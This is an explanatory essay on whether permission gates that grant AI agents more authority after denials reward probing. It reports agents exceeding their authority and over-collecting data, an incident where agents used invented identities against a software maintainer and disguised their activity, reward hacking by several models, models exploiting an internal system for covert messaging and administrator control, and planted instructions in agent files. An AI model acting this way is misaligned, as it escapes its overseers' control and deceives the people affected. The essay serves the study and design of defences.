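A gate that perfectly matched the user's wishes would have refused something in about one run in five. Every task had an authorised solution, so none of those refusals would have been evidence that the agent needed more authority. The figure doesn't measure how agents react to refusal, because nothing blocked them in these runs. The rate may well be lower in ordinary work, since Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known oversteps. They also looked only for actions specified in advance, so they could have missed others.

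More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the pressure was a planted malicious instruction (17.6%), so ruling out an attack doesn't show that a blocked attempt was necessary.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they did not. The difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area, but it is still only an association. The simulated user turned down any proposal that went too far, so some of the gap may come from agents complying with those refusals. That would be encouraging, since it would suggest that agents often accept a refusal when it answers a question they asked. But they consulted the user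 in only 31.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in only 8.3%.

The rates are much higher when the extra access looks useful. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed 648 tasks in which unauthorised access was tempting but meant to be unnecessary. In their main example, an agent already has the contact record it needs to draft a follow-up email, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email.

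Among the 13 models, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Cao and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary behaviour. For 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. But human auditors judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of a random sample of 20 tasks, so some of the oversteps may have reflected a real need.

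Collecting too much data early on was the most common overstep. A reviewer could easily mistake this for need, because the agent can truthfully say the records would improve its work. The reviewer would have to ask whether the email was acceptable without the records.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1% of runs on these tasks, although it almost never chose a powerful tool prematurely in the experiment on labels. The two studies measured different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large. A model can avoid tools that are clearly labeled as powerful and still read far more than its task requires. An operator who sees an agent handle one kind of authority well therefore learns little about how it will handle another.

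A low rate of overstepping can also be misleading, because an agent that does very little will seldom exceed its authority. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed just 27% of the tasks.

### How much agents reach for

Claude's choice of the full administrator role in Anthropic's billing case showed little about how much authority the task needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues suggest that an agent may pick whichever option looks easier, more flexible or more likely to succeed. If so, agents will tend to ask for broad roles because they rarely fail.

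Anthropic reports an even larger attempt from a long session, in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running containers). Claude had also queued deletions of unfinished training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran. Anthropic says that after the block in each of its three cases, Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user. Anthropic picked these examples to promote its product, so they can't show how often Claude responds this way to a block.

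The most serious recent case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

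AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the prompts set no specific restrictions on how to use the internet. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed the situation was fictional.

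Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, and part of it was a response to a refusal. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and when someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This is much stronger evidence of a problem than any number of identical retries, because the agent changed how it presented itself to the people who could refuse it. A gate's log might not show this deception, even if it recorded every retry.

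The agents also left messages and reusable accounts on a public site, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. Agents with no memory of earlier sessions can still be influenced by them, so similar denials in separate runs are not always independent evidence, even if nobody designed the agents to share information.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a hard task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions. But an agent misled by the prompt could have sincerely said that it needed to go beyond that scope. It actually needed an accurate description of the task, which extra permissions would not have provided.

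## Whether granting after denials rewards probing

In most of these experiments, an agent gained nothing lasting from a blocked attempt. In a denial-driven loop, it may gain a permission that makes its later work easier, so agents may come to make more such attempts. Training, selection or search within a task can cause this increase by favouring whatever behaviour gets permissions granted, even if the agent doesn't plan it or want power. This tendency is called *pressure on the gate* here.

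### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. An agent attempts something outside its authority. The attempt costs *c*, measured in units of the reward for one completed task. With probability *g* it leads to a grant, and the grant adds *v* to the agent's chance of success on each of *T* later tasks. Probing pays on average when:

```
g × v × T  >  c
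```

Suppose that one attempt in fifty leads to a grant, and that the grant adds five percentage points to the agent's success rate:

```
grant lasting 200 tasks:   0.02 × 0.05 × 200  =  0.2
grant lasting one task:    0.02 × 0.05 × 1    =  0.001
```

An attempt is worth a fifth of a task's reward with the long grant and a thousandth with the short one. If a blocked request wastes about 1% of the effort of a task, so that *c* is 0.01, probing is worthwhile only with the long grant. Even with a reviewer who turns down 98% of proposals, an agent that keeps trying would need only about 50 attempts per grant, and each long grant is worth ten tasks.

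Halving *g* reduces the incentive as much as halving *T*. *T* is easier to control because an operator can set an expiry date, while *g* depends on who or what approves the proposals. In the automatic mode of *AC4A* (2026), *g* is close to 1, so even a grant lasting one task would be worth 0.05, five times the assumed cost.

Adding a person may help less than one would hope. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote standing rules and could choose to be asked about certain actions. Agents carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of which users had approved when asked. This proportion isn't an estimate of *g*, because it leaves out the actions users refused.

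Some products also make *T* large without anyone deciding that it should be. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured the share of actions that would need approval in a fresh installation but run without asking once a user has approved other things. In Goose, an agent program, the share was 100% after a single harmless task. In Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. These approvals came from ordinary work, but a permission obtained by probing would last just as long.

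The cost *c* includes more than a wasted step. Users are less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake, according to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), so a clumsy attempt could make later grants less likely. An agent may also give up the reward it would have earned by doing the task properly, as in an experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model on programming problems where it could cheat, and penalised it whenever a simulated monitor flagged cheating. The monitor was right 90% of the time, with random errors. Cheating then earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the trained models behaved in line with that difference. Such simple arithmetic can therefore be a fair guide to what training produces.

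### How the gain could reach the agent

The incentive in the model matters only if the grant affects the agent's later behaviour. The argument therefore fails for an agent with fixed weights and no memory between sessions, if nobody uses its results to train or choose AI models and its attempts don't make reviewers more lenient. Granting after denials might still give that agent authority that no task needed, but it wouldn't train any agent to probe.

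Granting authority after denials can reward probing most directly through *reinforcement learning* (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. If developers put the gate inside the training environment, and a grant arrives in time to help the agent finish the same task, training will tend to reinforce the attempt that led to the grant.

How learners respond to a gate depends on the algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) built an environment where an agent could do a task honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent in a simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted its real action and the agent lost 3 points. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept trying to cheat and getting caught, because it learns as though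 nobody overrides its actions. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the behavior that scores highest, produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 runs.

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which reinforce the call the model wrote whether or not the gate let it run. In this respect, these methods are probably closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning. Unlike a refusal, a grant changes what the agent can do at later steps, and Q-learning does account for such changes. An algorithm that ignores refusals may therefore still learn from grants.

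The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents to fix bugs in public software while blocking their access to the later fixes. The developers had removed the easily found copies, but late in training the agents found new ways to reach the fixes online. The agents also needed the network to install packages and read documentation, so the developers strengthened the block instead of cutting off the network entirely. An agent that triggered the block received an explanation. When the developers then inspected the agents' work by hand, the cheating had effectively stopped.

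In that case the developers responded to repeated attempts by tightening the gate. A denial-driven loop with the same log would have found agents repeatedly trying to reach a code-hosting site during software work, which looks like a reasonable need. If it had granted access, training would have continued to reward agents for copying the answers.

Training often rewards an agent for one task at a time, so the agent earns nothing for actions that only help with the next 200 tasks. But developers can unintentionally reward such actions by choosing which agents to keep. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a game in which a learner that "cooperates" loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Learners trained only on their immediate reward almost never cooperated, as the researchers intended. But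 when the researchers trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, cooperation often spread, even though each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward.

Probing also involves a small loss now for a possible gain later. A company might try ten versions of an agent for a month each, let grants accumulate, and keep the version that finishes the most work. A version that probed in the first week would have extra permissions for the other three, so the company may well choose it without ever looking at a denial.

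As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most settings, though in one it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The method also didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. A simpler precaution for the company would be to give every version the same permissions and reset them before each trial.

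Some of Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted Q-learners came to cooperate without selection, because a learner that has been cooperating usually benefits from its previous round, so its cooperation coincides with high reward. Agents that probe could produce a similar pattern. They tend to hold more permissions, so their tasks go better, and a developer who trains a new model on records of successful tasks may also teach it to probe.

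An agent can also learn through its memory, without any training. It might save a note that the proxy refuses writes to GitHub at first but that someone usually approves a proposal. The note is accurate and even helpful, but it makes another attempt more likely. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, warn that if a system automatically adjusts authority to an agent's claimed need, the agent's memory and instructions, including anything an attacker has planted in them, help justify expanding that authority. They propose a ceiling that the user sets in advance. Evidence produced by the agent can raise or lower its authority below the ceiling, but only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling.

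In the model, such a ceiling limits *v*, because probing cannot gain the agent more than the user has already accepted. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes a working system with a similar restriction. Its controller can predict that an extra permission would help, but can add only permissions from a list set outside the agent. According to the paper, the system has not yet been tested against attacks on memory that carries over between tasks.

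The last way that granting after denials can reward probing is through the people who approve requests. In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) sets the goal that an authorisation system should learn from users' answers and ask less often about similar tasks. That is sensible for routine work, but the wish for fewer interruptions also gives people a reason to approve something broad when an agent interrupts them constantly, so *g* rises with the number of attempts even if the agent never learns anything.

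### Why a rewarded signal says less

Even a small reward for probing can make denials unreliable as evidence. According to *Goodhart's law*, as usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Denials are a weak measure of need. In the Boundary-Bench data, one denial raised the chance that a task needed more authority from 7.9% to 16.7%.

Suppose agents learn to attempt something forbidden in a certain share of the trials that would otherwise have contained no denials, whether or not the task needs it. With the same starting rates, the evidence weakens as follows:

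| Share of otherwise denial-free trials with a probe | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Chance that a task with a denial needs more authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.3 | 16.7% |
| Half | 1.3 | 10.0% |
| Nine in ten | 1.04 | 8.2% |

By the last row, the log barely improves a reviewer's decisions. Agents with genuine needs are also worse off, because their denials now look like other agents' denials.

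Economists have studied a purer version of this problem, called *cheap talk*, in which sending a message has no direct consequences and nobody can verify what it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a rough range within which the truth lies. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but the messages carry no information if their interests are exactly opposed.

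An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks shares the operator's interest in getting them done, but extra authority is useful to it whether or not it needs it. If one kind of message made a grant more likely, the agent would do best to send that message every time, and the operator would learn nothing from it. The same is largely true of blocked attempts that take the agent almost no effort and carry almost no penalty.

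A real cost on each attempt can help separate genuine need from convenience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines cases between cheap talk and statements that the receiver can verify. In the probing model, suppose a grant adds 0.5 to an agent's success rate where the need is genuine and 0.05 where it is only a convenience. With *g* at 0.02 and *T* at 200, an attempt is worth 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so any cost between those values deters only the attempts made for convenience. Honest agents also bear this cost, and the approach works only if somebody can set it in the right range.

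Agents may also know what the reviewer looks for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which designs a rule for sorting cases, and a Contestant, who learns the rule and can then alter its own case at some cost. The Jury wants to judge the case as it was before the alterations, so a good rule has to anticipate them.

If a rule allows an agent write access after three other methods have failed, agents that adapt to the rule will log three failures for every request, some of them from half-hearted attempts. If failing takes little effort, requiring ten failures would only lengthen the log. A better rule would depend on something the agent can't alter as easily, such as whether a known solution to the task still works under the current policy.

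### What happens when training rewards the wrong thing

Probing for grants would be a kind of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a training or evaluation measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. The large body of evidence on reward hacking in general bears on whether models would find and keep this strategy.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR found these cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and having another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. It thinks it may have missed many.

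One possible reason for the gap is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get around and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. (The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.) OpenShell gives agents a similar opportunity when it tells them which checks a rejected proposal triggered.

Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results for one task. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per version, the largest change is only three runs. Still, an operator shouldn't expect a prompt instruction against probing to cancel out a reward for it.

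Another METR observation may matter more for denials. On some programming tasks, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 seemed to have learned the habit in training, where it had presumably been rewarded. Similarly, an agent trained where probing brings grants might keep probing under a gate that never grants anything, and its new operator couldn't explain the denials by looking at the current set-up.

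*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured this kind of carry-over directly by training models on a task that allowed cheating and then testing them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 3% before training to 38% after it. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after an initial stage of training on examples to 17% after reinforcement learning.

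The effects may also spread beyond cheating. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, models that learned to hack also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. It helped more to tell models during training that hacking was acceptable, so that hacking did not also teach them to disobey. This suggests that developers who want agents to explore the limits of a gate in a training environment should say so, rather than let them learn that ignoring a prohibition works.

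Newer models still do this. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on software problems, and the auditing model judged that Opus had retrieved 63% of its successful solutions rather than working them out.

The 2026 case most like probing for authority happened at OpenAI. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed in early July, when the system crashed. It revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero thinks OpenAI had been reinforcing the search for exploits by training the models while their exploits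 were working. The case isn't a controlled experiment, and the models took the authority instead of being granted it, but it shows that extra authority can be useful enough in training that models keep finding ways to get it.

None of this shows how strong the effect would be when denials lead to grants of authority. Cheating on a test usually raises the score at once, whereas perhaps one blocked attempt in fifty leads to a grant, which may come hours later and improve results by only a few percentage points. Training may never pick up such a weak, delayed signal. An agent would learn much more easily from fast, automatic grants than from occasional approvals by a person, even if the average value per attempt were the same.

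Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains agents under a gate that loosens after denials. The nearest work trains in the opposite direction. Yang, Bu and colleagues trained models to choose the less powerful of two sufficient tools and move up only when necessary, which substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools. Training can therefore change how much authority a model reaches for, presumably in either direction. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa list as open the related question of whether agents hold back when they merely see the cost of extra privilege or only when something enforces a budget.

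It wouldn't be hard to test directly whether granting after denials rewards probing. Researchers could take tasks with known compliant solutions, such as those in Boundary-Bench, and train one group of agents under a fixed gate and another under a gate that sometimes turns denials into grants. If the second group made more forbidden attempts on tasks that never required them, that would directly support the argument. Researchers could also vary how long grants last to test the model's most useful prediction, then turn the grants off to see whether the extra attempts continue.

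### Rewarding the step without its later results

If probing pays because of what happens on later tasks, developers could keep those later results out of the training signal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval":

```
ordinary RL:   reward for this step + rewards from all later steps
MONA:          reward for this step + an overseer's judgement, made
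               before the outcome, of how useful the step will be
```

An agent trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that seemed sensible to the overseer. It gets no credit for a puzzling action that happens to produce a good result later.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. In one, an agent had to push a single block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents trained with a long enough horizon pushed a block in front of the camera and then scored twice. In another, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well with bad programs. In the third, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary. With ordinary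 RL, it learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and a monitor detected almost nothing. MONA prevented all three strategies.

The camera trick resembles probing for a grant because in both cases the agent first removes a limit and benefits later. Under MONA, the value of an attempt would depend on whether an overseer who knew the task and the policy thought it was a reasonable step, rather than being *gvT*. The overseer would disapprove of most out-of-scope attempts but would often approve of a clear report of missing access.

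It matters that the overseer judges before seeing the results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a second, unchanging model finish the loan decision and based approval on the outcome's score, the hidden hints came back. A team would make the same mistake if it trained its agents to produce "good" proposals and defined those as ones that later raised the completion rate, because that score reintroduces *T*.

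MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as a proposal written to sound more necessary than it is. Agents trained with it also miss good strategies that their overseers can't recognise in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. Careless selection would also undo its protection, given that Krueger and colleagues' learners were short-sighted too. Most teams would find it easier to start every training task with the same permissions and carry no grants over from one task to another.

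### The case for responding to denials

Ignoring denials would still be a mistake, because a false denial caused by a misspelled repository name could then block the documentation team for months. Zhang and Zhang similarly argue that narrow authority that can never change eventually stops a useful agent from working or brings back constant requests for confirmation.

Adding more checks can make this much worse for very little benefit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guardrails on requests whose correct answers came from existing access policies. A second guardrail model, added after the first, removed one wrong approval and vetoed 171 lawful requests. People who face that many pointless refusals can easily turn the gate off. That is clearly worse than a loop that occasionally rewards probing, because in the model's terms it grants everything, with certainty and with no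 end date.

This is a good argument against ignoring denials, but it doesn't follow that an attempt should make the agent itself more likely to get a grant. Someone can read the log, find the misspelled name and correct the rule for every agent. Agents that never tried the forbidden write then benefit as much as those that did, so a company comparing versions has no reason to favour the ones that probed. Krueger and colleagues' rotation follows the same logic.

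An operator can also treat an agent that stops and reports a missing permission at least as well as one that tries the action and is refused, so that the agent gains nothing by trying instead of asking. Agents may then ask too often, and somebody still has to check each request, because asking for a permission doesn't show that the agent needs it. But a needless request can't get through a faulty access check and carry out the action, as a needless attempt can.

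A grant limited to the current task lets someone who is stuck continue working, and at a 2% approval rate it leaves almost no reward for probing. It doesn't suit work that recurs every night, because people become careless when they approve the same access repeatedly. That work needs a longer grant, but longer grants also reward probing the most, so the decision to give one should rest on evidence that an agent can't produce just by trying again.

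## Testing whether the need is real

An agent can always make another attempt that gets blocked, so a test of need has to use other evidence, such as the wording of the task, a trial run under the current policy, or the judgement of the person who assigned the work. The quickest tests take seconds and can run before the agent starts, while the slowest take weeks. Most of these tests are better at ruling out a need than at proving one.

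### Reading the task before the agent runs

A program can read a task and predict which permissions it requires before the agent has attempted anything. If the gate later refuses an action, a reviewer can check whether the prediction included it. For the installation guide, the comparison might look like this:

```
task:       Correct the installation guide in acme/widget and publish it.

predicted:  read acme/widget
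            write acme/widget/docs/install.md

denied:     PUT acme/widget/docs/install.md     predicted
denied:     POST to an outside server           not predicted
```

Each task needs its own prediction because the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another (*SkillScope*, 2026). The prediction can be as narrow as a single operation. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes authorising, for example, a transfer of $100 to Bob instead of transfers in general.

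In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan built 600 workplace tasks for an invented company to test how well such predictions work. Each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. A human review of 60 tasks agreed almost perfectly with the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Noyan calculated that figure after the disagreements had been settled, so it is probably too high.

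Building the set also exposed mistakes in the company's policy. At first, 46 tasks required something their department's limits prohibited. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced that number to three. A real organisation could find some of its false denials in the same way, without waiting for an agent to run into them.

Noyan then tested two predictors in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. One was a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples. On the remaining 100 tasks, they did as follows:

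| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks missing at least one required permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a required permission, and on average at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

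The predictions still removed a lot of unnecessary authority. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, department limits alone removed 27.9% of the total, weighted by risk, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. However, these figures also include permissions that the tasks needed. The model alone removed 84.2%, and the department limits added the last 0.2 points by taking required permissions away from two tasks.

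One task in five is missing something it needs, so a reviewer can't dismiss a denied action just because the model didn't predict it. An unpredicted action is only a reason to look at the task. More capable models make similar errors. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to write file permissions for 120 command-line tasks, and they often left out necessary access while granting access that the task never used. More reasoning didn't fix this, but it helped to have the models first simulate the task to list everything it might touch, then check each entry for relevance and sensitivity.

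All of Noyan's tasks were legitimate, but anyone who can write part of a task description can get the predictor to add permissions. The predictor should therefore read only what the person who assigned the task wrote, not comment threads or files the agent finds later.

Even when a task is perfectly understood, more than one permission may qualify as the least it needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two permissions is sufficient. One covers 286 operations and allows changes to data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across far more services. Neither contains the other, so which one is "least" depends on whether the organisation is more worried about changes or disclosure.

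Xu found several such answers for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's permission tables and about 30% of tasks built from the tables for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data. These rates don't measure how often this happens in the work that agents actually do. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right, since an agent's proposal normally includes only the one it happened to choose.

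### Needs that appear during the work

Some needs only become apparent once the agent has started. Suppose it opens the installation guide and finds that a script generates the guide from a template in a second repository. It now has to write to that repository, which nobody could have predicted from the task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* gives this as a reason permissions fixed at installation don't suit agents, whose plans depend on what their tools return.

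The system can respond with a new prediction, but something other than the agent should first confirm the discovery, for example by checking that the script really reads that template. Otherwise someone could plant a comment falsely claiming that the task needs a second repository, and the agent could be given access to it.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more general design for changing needs, which they call *elastic least privilege*. An agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can temporarily lease more, within limits set by its owner. Each minute of a lease uses up part of the agent's budget, which refills over time. Some combinations are forbidden however much budget remains. In particular, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside.

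The price depends on how powerful the borrowed permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

```
power:       read 1, write 3, administer 9
multiplier:  1.5 with one of the three risky properties
             3 with two of them
             the system refuses the third

read a public repository's code:       1 × 1.5      =  1.5 per minute
read and write that code:              (1 + 3) × 3  =  12 per minute
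```

In this example, the agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and writing to a public repository would add the second property. An agent that reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both would be charged 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. An agent that borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start would be charged 240.

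The surcharge grows with each recent request, including refused ones, and fades over time. A refusal therefore makes the next request more expensive, whereas in a denial-driven loop a refusal makes a grant more likely. Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent that obeys a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed eight private repositories before it could afford no more, and the owner received its other 22 requests as a single question. The ban on risky combinations stopped the agent from publishing the code. The simulation only illustrates the design, and nobody has shown that real agents would economise when they see the prices.

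The design also includes a test of need. If an agent has borrowed the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the permission becomes a candidate for the baseline at an audit, and the owner decides whether to add it. This is better than counting denials, because the agent had to give something up for each loan. But an agent can borrow things it doesn't need, and it gains the most from probing when it can win a long grant, such as a permanent place in the baseline. Before agreeing, the owner should find out whether the tasks can be done without the permission.

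### Looking for another route

A successful run without a permission is the best evidence that the task doesn't need it. If the organisation already has a worked solution, it can replay it under the current policy, as Davidovich and colleagues did for Boundary-Bench. If the replay fails, a person or a different agent can look for another way to do the task under that policy.

That search can eliminate most of the apparent need for more access. The benchmark's own solutions used 30 internet domains, and the strictest policy blocked 21 of them. A tool that turned each blocked domain into a proposal would have produced 21 proposals, but only one task was impossible because of a blocked site. For the others, the researchers found equivalent material on a permitted site or found that the download was unnecessary.

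Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, automate a similar search. Their program examines the instruction files that software projects provide for coding agents, in which an attacker can plant requests. It lists the permissions that a file asks for, then runs the task once with all of them and once with each permission removed:

```
everything the file asks for       task passes its tests
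without reading the archive        task passes its tests
without the file-transfer tool     task passes its tests
without the outside connection     task passes its tests
```

In this example, the task is to rename a function, and a planted instruction tells the agent to upload an archive first. The task passes after each removal, so it needs none of the three permissions. The program first checks that each removal reduced the agent's access. If another rule still lets the agent read the archive, a successful run without the first permission doesn't show that the task can be done without that access.

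The program flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. Shi and colleagues tested every file with the same renaming task and one model, so the results may differ for harder work. Removing permissions one at a time can also make each of two editing tools look unnecessary, even if the agent needs one of them.

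A failed run is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. One statistics task in Boundary-Bench failed in all 36 trials under the strictest policy, even though the researchers had a compliant solution. The agents nearly always calculated the right answers but left the software where a new session couldn't find it.

Repeating the run is a slow way to test whether the agent needs more authority. Under the strictest policy, one agent solved the image-recognition task 29% of the time. At that rate, three independent attempts would all fail 36% of the time, and ten would all fail 3% of the time. A person who knows the software may be able to settle the question faster.

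The agent that would gain the permission shouldn't do the search, because it can search badly. It also shouldn't write the tests, because it could define the upload as part of finishing the task. The opposite error is to accept a route that only appears to work. Davidovich and colleagues had to replace one of their own early solutions, for a task that involved scanned documents, because it skipped the text recognition it was supposed to perform.

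### Counting tasks and asking their owners

If nobody finds an acceptable route, the next step is to find out how much work the refusal affects. A count of denials can mislead, because a few tasks can produce many of them. In Boundary-Bench, five tasks accounted for half of all denials under the strictest policy. It is more useful to count distinct tasks and their owners, the people who assigned the tasks and will use the results. Six denials across four tasks and three owners suggest a gap in the policy, even though twenty denials from one task may suggest only a single persistent problem.

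Agents can inflate this count by splitting their work into subtasks, so it should include only tasks that a person created. Several tasks may also be blocked for the same reason. If four teams copied the same faulty template, they have one problem, and correcting the template may solve it without a new permission.

Someone should then ask each owner whether the refused action belongs to the task. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* often guessed at details missing from their instructions, and only the owner may be able to supply those. For the guide, the question could be as short as this:

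```
You asked for:  a corrected installation guide in acme/widget
The agent tried to:  write to docs/install.md in acme/widget
Was this part of what you asked for?
```

The question leaves out the agent's argument for the permission. Parkinson and colleagues recommend explaining permission requests using only facts that trusted software has recorded, because a planted instruction can control the agent's own account. An agent can also argue well for something its owner never wanted.

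Owners make mistakes too. In the study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 205 people set data permissions for an imagined assistant, and they commonly gave it too much access or too little. People may also agree out of habit. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). It's therefore better to ask owners when their answer won't unblock anything, so that they don't say yes just to get back to work. A reviewer can also include an action that clearly has nothing to do with the task. If an owner says it belongs, that owner's other answers are weak evidence.

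### Granting to a random half

Even if the owner says the action is part of the agent's job, the organisation doesn't yet know how much the permission would help. The most direct way to find out is an experiment in which the organisation picks a type of task in advance, grants the permission for a random half of those tasks, and withdraws it when each one ends. Because the tasks are split at random, a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the permission. Denial logs can't show how much the permission would help, as Davidovich and colleagues acknowledge about their own data.

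The results should cover success, cost and whether the agents used the permission at all:

| What happens in the half with the permission | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Agents use it and complete many more tasks | The tasks need it |
| Agents use it and complete as many tasks for much less money or time | Another route exists, and the owner has to judge whether its cost is acceptable |
| Agents use it, but success and cost stay the same | The permission is a convenience |
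| Agents hardly use it | The denials had some other cause |

The number of tasks required depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is:

```
tasks in each half  =  16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

p = average success rate across the two halves
d = difference in success rates
```

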